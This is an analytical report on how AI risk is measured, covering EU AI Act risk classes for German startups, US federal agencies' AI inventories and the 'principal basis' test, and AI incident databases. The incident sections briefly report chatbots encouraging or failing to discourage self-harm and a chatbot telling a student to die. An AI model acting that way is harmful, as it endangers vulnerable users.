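High-risk startups were concentrated in health care and transport. Many were also "cross-industry" startups, whose products suit any kind of company, with recruitment software a typical example. By business function, the high-risk share was highest in human resources, as in 2023. Marketing and customer support had many startups in the transparency class, while those in production and research were mostly minimal-risk. The high-risk share varied little by region, ranging from 22 to 27 percent in the five German states with the most AI startups.

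The language models alone would have put 197 startups, or 35 percent, in the high-risk class, but the reviewers moved 49 of these to the minimal-risk class and six to the transparency class. They moved no startups into the high-risk class. Perhaps the models applied the high-risk label so readily that they missed no high-risk startups. But the reviewers began with the models' answers, which may have made them less likely to notice a high-risk use that all five models had missed.

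The institute also has a stake in the subject. It helps companies comply with the Act, the Bavarian digital ministry paid for the study, and the study recommends delaying some of the rules. A high figure makes the case for compliance help and for delay look stronger. But the institute published its code and its instructions to the models, and its reviewers mostly corrected the result downwards.

### Testing the 25.4 percent

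The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent does not apply to German AI startups. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute measured a share of companies, so the share of products is probably lower than 25.4 percent.

The published totals give a rough idea of how much lower. The average startup had 2,451 ÷ 628 ≈ 3.9 uses of AI. If the 559 classified startups were average in this respect, they had about 2,180 uses. At one extreme, each of the 142 high-risk startups has a single high-risk use:

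142 ÷ 2,180 ≈ 6.5%

At the other extreme, everything these 142 startups make is high-risk, so the share of uses that are high-risk is also about 25 percent. One way to estimate where the share falls in this range is to assume that high-risk uses are scattered among startups at random. If q is the share of uses that are high-risk, the chance that a startup with 3.9 uses has at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)^3.9. Setting this equal to 0.254 gives q ≈ 7 percent. The actual share is probably higher because high-risk uses cluster, as a company that makes one tool for recruiters will often make another.

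Much of the range from 6.5 to 25 percent overlaps with the Commission's, so the study doesn't show that the Commission was wrong about applications. It is more relevant to another prediction in the 2021 assessment, that the "vast majority" of small and medium-sized companies would not be affected at all. For companies built around AI, one in four is a lot more than that prediction suggests. But most small companies do not sell AI, so the prediction may still hold for small companies in general.

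The 69 unclassified startups add more uncertainty. If none of them is high-risk, the high-risk share falls to 142 of 628, or 22.6 percent. If all of them are, it rises to 211 of 628, or 33.6 percent. The minimal-risk share could likewise be anywhere from 43 to 54 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but even if all 69 were high-risk, about two thirds of the startups would have no high-risk use.

A bigger problem is that startups are not typical of AI in use. Large companies run many of the systems that people meet every day, including spam filters and product suggestions, and the sample contains none of these. This probably makes the high-risk share too high for AI as a whole. The sample also leaves out most government software, which probably makes the share too low, because several of the Act's eight sensitive areas concern the state. Of the 369 startups that the researchers could assign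 to an industry, only 10 were in the group that covers public administration, defence, aerospace and social security.

*EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) screened 50 European AI companies using public information and found that 74 percent had high-risk systems. Its sources included medical device filings and filings with banking regulators, which suggests that many of the companies were in heavily regulated fields. With so few companies, choosing others could easily give a very different result.

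### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The institute's researchers also left out a rule that could make the high-risk share smaller. A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses can escape the class if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it has no material influence on a decision. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, and a system has to meet at least one:

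- It does a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
- It improves the result of something that a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's judgement without proper human review.
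- It prepares for a later assessment, for example by translating the documents in a file.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. A program that scores job applicants would therefore remain in the high-risk class, though one that converts their CVs into a standard format might be exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

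The provider decides whether its system qualifies, just as it decides the system's class. Under the version of the law in force in May 2026, the provider must write down its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in a register. National authorities can ask to see the reasons.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, explain how it thinks companies should apply these rules. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that the draft interprets the exemption narrowly. Under the draft, a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to approve its output. The Commission reasons that a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is already a duty for high-risk systems, so it can't also exempt a system from that class. It can help a provider only as evidence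 that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

The draft would also stop companies from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a system into modules. Suppose recruitment software has one module that extracts work histories from CVs, another that compares them with the job description, and a third that produces a ranking. The first module might look procedural on its own, but if the combined output materially influences who gets the job, the Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A module can keep the exemption only if it is truly separable and doesn't feed into the decision.

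Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December.

Nobody knows how many of the 142 high-risk startups could use the exemption. If one in five had only exempt uses, the high-risk share would fall from 25.4 percent to about 20 percent. A narrow reading of the exemption makes a much larger drop unlikely, especially since scoring and ranking people usually involves profiling. The institute finished its study before the draft came out, so its reviewers interpreted the high-risk list without the Commission's examples.

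### The same tool in different classes

A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, so many of the hard cases in the startup study involved one technology with several possible uses. A program that predicts when a machine will need repair is probably low-risk in a factory, but it may be high-risk for a wind turbine, which may count as critical infrastructure.

A system's risk class sometimes depends on the data it uses. An AI system that plans a shop's staff shifts from expected customer numbers will probably be low-risk, but it could easily become high-risk if it also considers the characteristics of individual employees. The two versions might look identical on the website of the startup that sells them.

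This explains most of the 69 unclassified startups. One monitors lithium-ion batteries to make them last longer and work more safely. Whether this is high-risk depends on what the batteries power and on whether the software performs a safety function. Another tracks people's movements in ordinary video for sports clubs and medical clinics, and it was unclear from its website whether it could also identify the people filmed.

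A customer can also change a tool's risk class. Under the Act, a company that gives a low-risk tool a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. For example, if an employer used a general document tool to choose between job applicants, the tool's maker might still truthfully describe it as low-risk. No study of websites would detect this, so counting products by their advertised purpose could miss some high-risk use, though how much is unknown.

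### Legal class and actual harm

The ten criteria Commission officials used in 2021 included how severe a possible harm would be and whether it was reversible. A high-risk label is therefore some evidence that a system's mistakes could seriously hurt someone. The label mainly helps us estimate severity, one of the three factors in expected harm (probability × severity × number of people), and only for a type of use.

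A product's legal risk class gives little information about how likely it is to cause harm. An accurate exam-grading system and a terrible one are in the same class. Software in medical devices is often classed as high-risk because product safety law already requires an outside check, which should make it safer than a similar product that nobody has checked. Health care was the largest industry in the startup study, with 66 of the 369 startups that had an industry label, so much of the high-risk group may be products that were strictly controlled before the AI Act existed.

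The label doesn't depend on how many people use a system either. Providers must classify a system before they put it on the market, and according to the Commission's draft, a system can be high-risk without being in use. A startup with no customers therefore counts the same in these studies as one whose software screens a million job applicants.

A system outside the high-risk class can still do serious damage. Under the Commission's draft, software that assesses whether a company can repay a loan is not high-risk as long as it does not evaluate anyone's personal finances. This applies even when the company's owner personally backs the loan, because the main beneficiary is the company. Software that made the same assessment for a personal loan would be high-risk. Yet wrongly refusing a company loan could bankrupt a small firm and put its staff out of work.

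Sorting products one at a time also hides the risk of a flaw in a model many of them share. Most of the generative AI startups are in the transparency or minimal-risk class, and the institute warns that German startups increasingly depend on general-purpose models from outside the EU.

Studies that sort AI products by legal risk class are better evidence of how many companies the law's strict rules will apply to than of how much harm AI does. They also rely on sellers' descriptions of their products. The organisations that use a system know more about its real purpose, and some public bodies now publish lists of the AI systems they use and identify those they judge could seriously affect people.

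## Government registers of AI in use

Since December 2020, US federal agencies have had to publish lists of the ways they use AI. The first Trump administration introduced the requirement, Congress later made it law, and the Biden administration added questions about risk. The officials who fill in these lists should know more about what the software is for than researchers who read startups' websites. But they also decide how risky each use is, and a high-risk label means more work for their own agency.

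The lists for 2025 contain 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies labelled 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, "high-impact". This appears to support the claim that most AI is low-risk, at least in one very large organisation, but how strongly depends on what agencies leave out of the lists and how they apply the label.

### What the US inventory includes

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines agencies' lists of AI uses into one inventory. Each entry is a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI for its work. Agencies must include uses that are in development, in a pilot or in operation, and those they have dropped since the previous year's list. AI built into other software counts too. When officials are unsure whether to include a use, they should list it.

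The inventory leaves out some of the uses most likely to be serious. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't report at all, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. The inventory also doesn't cover the work of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, according to Valerie Wirtschafter's analysis of it in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026). Agencies may withhold a use from the public version if the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment.

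Many of the most harmless uses are also missing. OMB names 20 common uses that an agency can report as a group, including sorting incoming email, drafting documents, planning travel routes and unlocking a phone by face. An agency has to list one of these separately only if it is high-impact. Yet these are the AI tools that most federal employees encounter. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the main federal agencies had given a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

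If each of the 41 agencies in Wirtschafter's analysis had listed all 20 common uses separately, and none was high-impact, the inventory would have 820 more entries and the high-impact share would fall from 12.3 to 10.0 percent. Including the missing military and intelligence uses would probably raise the share, but the public cannot estimate by how much.

### Counting entries

Published figures for the inventory's growth from 2024 to 2025 range from 69 to 105 percent. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the higher figure, based on a 2024 total of 1,757 use cases. Wirtschafter's figure of 69 percent implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The smaller total may come from an earlier version of the 2024 inventory.

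Neither percentage measures how fast the government adopted AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which was more than a quarter of the total increase, but the agency told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. It had started to list research and development projects that it previously left out. Agencies also differ in what they list as a separate use of AI. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally several times, while others did not list them at all. Microsoft's Copilot accounts for 102 entries.

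Much of what agencies listed was not yet in normal use. Where the stage is known, nearly 60 percent of entries were in development or in a pilot, and agencies had retired about 9 percent of all entries. If both figures hold for the whole inventory, only about 30 percent, or roughly 1,100 entries, were fully in operation. The claim that most deployed AI is low-risk is about these 1,100. Their high-impact share could be higher or lower than the 12.3 percent, depending on whether agencies take longer to put risky uses into operation.

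NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research because safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. If so, a low count of high-impact uses partly reflects caution about risky uses, and the count could rise as projects mature.

### Where the high-impact uses are

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former soldiers, reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Those 215 uses made up 59 percent of its 367 entries. In the rest of the government, 230 of 3,244 entries, or 7 percent, were high-impact.

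The amount of medical work Veterans Affairs does can't fully explain the gap, because the Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list of any agency, with 447 entries, and labelled very few of them high-impact. Veterans Affairs seems to apply the label broadly. Government Executive reports that the department's high-impact uses include a voice bot for call centres as well as a tool that summarises patients' clinical data. In Europe, such a bot would probably fall into the transparency class.

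Wirtschafter's figures for what agencies use AI for show how many uses in sensitive fields don't have the label. Outside Veterans Affairs, three departments and the Social Security Administration listed 362 uses that support law enforcement, health care or benefits:

| Agency | Field | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Law enforcement | 170 |
| Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 |
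| Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 |
| Social Security Administration | Services and benefits | 17 |

All agencies outside Veterans Affairs together reported only 230 high-impact uses, so at least 132 of the 362, and probably many more, did not have the label. The missing labels are not necessarily mistakes, because sensitive fields include low-risk tasks too, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. But they mean the 12.3 percent figure depends heavily on how officials judge each task.

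### Why the high-impact share fell

Riskier uses made up 16.5 percent of the total in 2024. By 2025 their number had grown but their share had fallen. The Trump administration had by then replaced the label for such uses and the test for applying it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Role of the AI's output in a decision | Controls or significantly influences it | Is a principal basis for it |
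| Uses with the label | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 16.5% | 12.3% |

Two changes in reporting could account for most of the fall. One is that NASA added hundreds of entries to its list, only one of them a high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 444 of 3,186, or 13.9 percent.

The new test also lowered the share of labelled uses. Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses in both inventories by agency and name. Of the 207 that had the older label, 175 kept an equivalent one, and eight other uses gained one, so the number of labelled uses fell by 12 percent, to 183. If the same had happened across the whole 2024 inventory, the labelled share would have dropped from 16.5 to about 14.6 percent, close to the 13.9 percent for 2025 without NASA. The estimate is rough, because Wirtschafter could not match uses that agencies had renamed. Still, the drop is weak evidence that federal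 AI became less risky in 2025.

Nine of the 32 downgraded uses are in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason for the downgrade was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The eight upgraded uses include tools for medical billing and diagnosis.

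### The "principal basis" test

Some kinds of use, such as identifying people by their faces or deciding whom to hire, are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can still conclude that a particular use is not. The 2025 inventory lists 110 such cases in a separate category. Counting them as high-impact would raise the high-impact share from 12.3 percent to 15.4 percent, closing most of the gap with the 2024 figure.

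Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified these decisions with the "principal basis" test, which she called "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Most risky AI informs a person who then decides, and it can be very hard to tell whether its output was a principal basis for the decision. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

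A test like Friedler's would be simpler to apply, but it would also cover tools that hardly affect the outcome, such as one that puts a case file in order. The argument for a narrower test is that safeguards take staff time, which agencies should spend where software matters most. However, agencies can only use the test to direct that time well if officials apply it consistently, and they have not. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency ICE removed the high-impact label from uses when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency CBP kept the label on its uses even when it noted that the output was not the sole basis for action.

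Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, but only one labeled it high-impact. PATTERN predicts how likely federal prisoners are to commit another crime, and officials have used it to help determine who is eligible for early release.

### The 2026 memo on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, applied the test to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies several common uses are generally not high-impact, including writing job announcements, checking files before an offer and, most importantly, evaluating applicants.

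OPM argues that software's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data behind it, examines the reasoning and then adopts the result. It says that having a human present is not enough, and that the official's own review must supply the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and that using it alongside human judgement leads to better outcomes. OPM also reminded agencies that they may use high-impact AI as long as they apply the safeguards.

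Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the part about evaluating job applicants. Under the memo, software can assess, summarise and recommend candidates without the required safeguards, although its advice will probably have a large effect on who is hired.

The strength of this objection depends on what officials do in practice. Suppose 500 people apply for a post, software ranks them, and an official carefully studies the top 20. The official's judgement may well decide who is chosen from those 20, but the ranking has in effect rejected the other 480. OPM's reasoning holds only if someone independently reviews those applications too, which would lose much of the time the software saves.

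The European Commission's draft guidelines take nearly the opposite approach and classify such software as high-risk even when a person reviews its output. American and European counts of the same hiring tools could therefore differ widely in the share they classify as high-risk. Neither count would measure how often the tools reject good candidates.

### Missing information about safeguards

For each high-impact use in full operation, an agency must report, among other things, whether it tested the system beforehand, assessed its impact, monitors it for harmful effects and lets people appeal. Wirtschafter found that more than 85 percent of these uses lacked some of the required information. That figure includes uses for which the agency described a safeguard as still in progress.

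An agency may have a safeguard in place even if it leaves the answer blank. Veterans Affairs published less about its precautions in 2025 than in 2024. Friedler said the department might be as careful as before and have chosen to publish less, but was "a lot less" confident of its care after the change. The department reported nearly half of all high-impact uses, so its omissions also make the government-wide data less complete.

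Complete answers would also not show whether most systems carry little or no risk. Most of the safeguard questions are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without publishing the results. OMB asks agencies to describe the potential impacts of a high-impact use, but not to report how many people it affects or how often the system makes mistakes. Two of the three factors in expected harm are therefore missing even for the uses that agencies consider most serious. For other uses, agencies don't have to answer the safeguard questions.

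The rules may also encourage agencies to drop the high-impact label. Agencies had until early April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to their high-impact uses or stop them, and removing the label removes that duty. Around that time, several agencies changed their lists, adding detail or in some cases removing the label. They may have had good reasons, since a closer look can show that the first label was wrong. Still, a fall in the number of high-impact uses after such a deadline is weak evidence that risk has fallen.

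### An outside check on one agency

When agencies fill in a register themselves, someone else has to check for uses they forgot or hid. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports loans to small firms, published the results of such a check. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot missing from the SBA's list, which uses AI to look for fraud in loans from the COVID-19 pandemic. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it said it was expanding its anti-fraud work with the company.

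The inspector general believed that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. They could argue that a flag only starts an investigation and that people decide what happens next. But a business owner may be investigated because of the software, which is serious even if no charge follows.

The SBA published its first list in March 2026, two months late, and had no working process for identifying high-impact uses. It accepted the inspector general's recommendation to improve that process. Because the SBA was not a typical agency, its case can't show how many uses are missing elsewhere. But the inspector general considered the missing pilot high-impact, and errors of this kind could affect the high-impact count proportionally more than the total. If agencies across the government had overlooked 50 such uses, adding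 them would raise the total by 1.4 percent and the high-impact count by 11 percent.

### AI in the EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and supervises their use of AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary survey, *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies*. Institutions took part voluntarily and reported both the systems they used and those they planned.

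The EDPS's plan *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) reports that the survey identified "more than one hundred" AI systems in use or in development. Under the same plan, the EDPS will supervise hundreds of systems in about 80 institutions, so the survey probably missed many. The EDPS's later summaries describe where the potentially high-risk systems are but give no percentage to compare with the American 12.3 percent.

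AI use in EU institutions follows a pattern similar to that in the American inventory. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Annual Report 2025* (2026), most institutions use ready-made products from outside suppliers, and many of their systems were still in development or being piloted. Systems that could seriously affect people were more likely to be in migration, law enforcement and employment. Generative AI was the most common type overall, but the EDPS found that other kinds of machine learning dominated among the potentially high-risk systems. The study of German startups had a similar result.

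Institutions reported little profiling in their potentially high-risk systems, and some relied on the Article 6(3) exemption, which doesn't apply to systems that profile people. An institution that misjudges whether its software profiles people could therefore also misjudge the software's risk class, and a survey based on its answers would repeat both errors.

The EDPS also asked institutions to check for AI practices that the Act bans, stop any they found and report back. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, told members of the European Parliament that no institution had reported any (*Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, 2026). This is reassuring, since the banned practices are few and some, such as social scoring, would be hard to overlook. The evidence would be stronger if inspectors had examined the systems, because an institution that misunderstood a ban would also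 have reported nothing.

Outsiders can check a self-assessment if they know it exists. The American inventory lists the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, so Wirtschafter and Friedler could criticise the agencies' reasoning. The AI Act's duty to register exempt systems serves the same purpose for companies, but the European Commission later proposed dropping it to reduce paperwork. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, opposed the change in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor. Without the duty, the public register would omit the systems whose low-risk status most needs checking.

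## Records of AI incidents

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems in any risk class, whereas government registers depend on officials' judgement of risk. The databases could show whether harm comes mostly from a few kinds of use, as advocates of concentrating scrutiny on those uses assume, or from products across the market. But nearly all entries come from the news, which limits what counting them can show.

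### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts any alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part. Volunteers send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors decide which of them describe a distinct incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and that most of these people find cases by reading the news. A second collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also relies on people to choose its cases and has more than 2,200 of them, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

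The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its data from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. In many of them, nobody was harmed. One listed hazard was the news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to slow down the development of their most advanced models. Another entry for the same day seems to cover the same announcement.

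The three collections overlap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled them in September 2026, removed the hazards and merged the duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, about a third of the monitor's headline total.

New entries are arriving faster. Daniel Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 additions to the AIID from August to October 2025, and the next edition (2026) covers 108 from the following three months. The August 2026 roundup covers 148 from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. But Atherton warns against treating the roundups as measures of how often harm happens. For example, at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, where Atherton searched the local press for older cases after noticing fake videos in reports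 about its election.

### RiskNet

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a much larger collection. They started with 683 million records, including news archives, trending topics on Chinese platforms, the AIID and AIAAIC, and a commercial set of negative Chinese news stories about AI. They then worked in four steps:

1. Software searched the general news archives for articles whose main keywords matched a list of more than 100 AI terms. With the collections that were already about AI, this gave about 5.35 million records.
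2. A language model picked out about 777,000 that described a risk from AI, and separated concrete events from general discussion. An event needed an identifiable actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place. This left 264,776 reports.
3. For each report, software found the most similar ones, and a trained model judged pair by pair whether they described the same event.
4. Software grouped the matching reports into incidents. A report could join a group only if it matched every report already there. Under a looser rule, chains of partial matches had produced one giant "incident" with more than 260,000 reports.

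The result was 54,386 incidents, 30 percent of them based on a single report each. The true number is probably lower, because the method sometimes counts one incident as several. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on reports of 351 known incidents, it produced 476. If it overcounts at the same rate in the full collection, the reports describe about 40,000 incidents.

The most common type was a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that the AI did its job badly (19.8 percent). Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm followed (18.2 percent), then fraud and targeted manipulation (11.8 percent), and false or misleading information (11.1 percent). These percentages are rough because the model that assigned the types scored only 0.58 in testing, on a scale where 1 means no missed or wrong labels. Two thirds of the reports also came from the commercial Chinese dataset, whose seller had already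 selected for bad news. A type describes what went wrong but does not identify the product, so "lack of capability" could apply to a car that hits a cyclist or a chatbot that invents a court case.

Zhang and colleagues also used a model to label each incident with one of the EU AI Act's four risk classes. The model was right in only 54 percent of test cases, so its breakdown is no use as evidence of how much recorded harm comes from systems that the law considers low-risk. Experts checked the labels of 2,285 incidents by hand, with two working independently and a third settling disagreements, but the paper doesn't report how many of those incidents fall into each class. Even experts may struggle to assign a class, because news stories seldom mention a system's intended purpose.

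### Which uses cause the recorded incidents

Atherton's roundup is a small but useful alternative, since a person who knew the cases sorted all 148 by theme.

| Theme | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Cars, robots and other machines | 18 |
| Fake or abusive sexual images | 12 |
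| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies, surveillance and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Scams, political influence, sexual images, and privacy and identity account for 76 of the 148 incidents. Most of these involve fake pictures, voices or videos, and the tools that make these fakes generally fall into the AI Act's transparency class. The last two rows, which are closest to the Act's list of sensitive uses, contain 13 incidents, or 9 percent. Adding every incident involving a car or robot raises the share to 21 percent.

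So most recorded incidents seem to involve products outside the AI Act's high-risk class, which is a reason not to treat that class as a list of the AI that does harm. It is a weaker objection to the Act itself, which leaves fraud to the criminal law. The table also gives a scam that cost one family a vet's fee the same weight as a wrongful arrest, so it can't show which theme causes the most expected harm.

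Deliberate misuse is also common in larger counts. A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to sort the AIID's incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a version of the tracker with 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567 of these, or 38 percent, and failures and limitations of the AI itself account for 21 percent. Malicious use makes up 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues pooled.

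The ranking changes if researchers sort incidents by harm instead of cause. *AI Harmonics* (2025) found that harm to human rights and civil liberties was the most frequent category in a hand-labelled sample of AIAAIC's incidents. The two results are compatible because a fake nude image, for example, is both a malicious use and a violation of someone's rights.

None of Atherton's themes is about spam filters or shopping suggestions. This may be because such tools are harmless, or because their failures are not newsworthy enough to be reported. However, the OECD's monitor has an entry on a $126 million settlement between Iowa and Meta over claims that Meta's social media platforms harmed children's mental health. Those platforms use AI to choose which posts people see, much as a shop's software chooses which products to suggest.

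### What companies tell their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the databases to find out whether companies had warned of the harms that later occurred. Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose any risk a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI in at least one incident. They sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. They used language models for most of the sorting, and the models' labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

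For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event:

| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings mentioned the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

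Companies that supplied the AI involved in an incident had warned of that type of risk beforehand in 58 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for companies that only used someone else's AI. When a company had not mentioned the risk before the incident, it did so afterwards in only 9 percent of cases. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and one misleading answer in Google Search is trivial next to Alphabet's revenue, so a company's silence doesn't mean that it considered its product harmless. Disclosure has improved, and the share of incidents that no warning covered fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But the improvement may be partly superficial, since almost half of the valid matches between warnings and incidents relied on a general sentence about the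 company's AI as a whole.

Under the AI Act, providers have to judge the risk to other people, which is a different question, and Allmendinger and colleagues did not test how well providers judge it. Still, a company has good reason to track failures that could bring lawsuits, and much less reason to look for harm spread across the public. Its view that a product is low-risk is therefore better evidence about the first kind of harm than the second.

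Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the 1,901 incidents. That share is weak evidence that risk is concentrated in these companies. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which has more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The five are also very large, and a company with billions of users will have many incidents even if its products are unusually safe.

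### The missing denominator

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Any of the three could make the number rise. Only the second measures how dangerous a product is to use, and calculating it requires knowing how many times the product was used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, where a count of crashes is not an estimate of risk without the amount of driving that produced them. For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows the amount of use.

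Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often Americans talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbots encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

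The rate of bad replies per conversation fell by almost half (last row), but the number of bad replies rose by about two thirds, or 1.6 million. A product can therefore become safer to use while the total harm from it grows. Entries in the database rose sixfold (first row), which on its own would suggest that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this figure to all chatbots, using web traffic to estimate how many Americans used them. They took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests of its successive models, which imply bad replies in about 60 percent of cases until July 2025 and 8 percent by the end of that year. OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the real rates were probably lower.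 After allowing for errors in their figures, the researchers estimated a 59 percent probability that the rate had fallen while use grew, a 10 percent probability that it had risen, and a 31 percent probability of no clear trend.

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems whose incidents can be compared with a good measure of how much they are used. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID). The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never recorded more than four incidents a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the AIID's count stayed flat while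 incidents per million miles fell, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, finds that across the market as a whole, use of AI is growing substantially faster than incidents. This held when its researchers varied their assumptions. However, their index of incidents mixes real harm with foiled attempts and lawsuits, and their measure of use covers mainly consumer products. The OECD's page for its incident monitor says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while its presentation of the data, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, describes the share as stable. But news is a poor measure of use, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share of incidents even if AI were no safer.

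### What becomes news

Some harms are much more likely than others to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and record it. The record has to reach somebody who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

Small differences at each filter compound into a large one. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six filters and a quiet one has a 50 percent chance. Then 53 percent of the dramatic failures (0.9^6) enter the database, compared with 1.6 percent of the quiet ones (0.5^6). If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain 34 dramatic failures for every quiet one.

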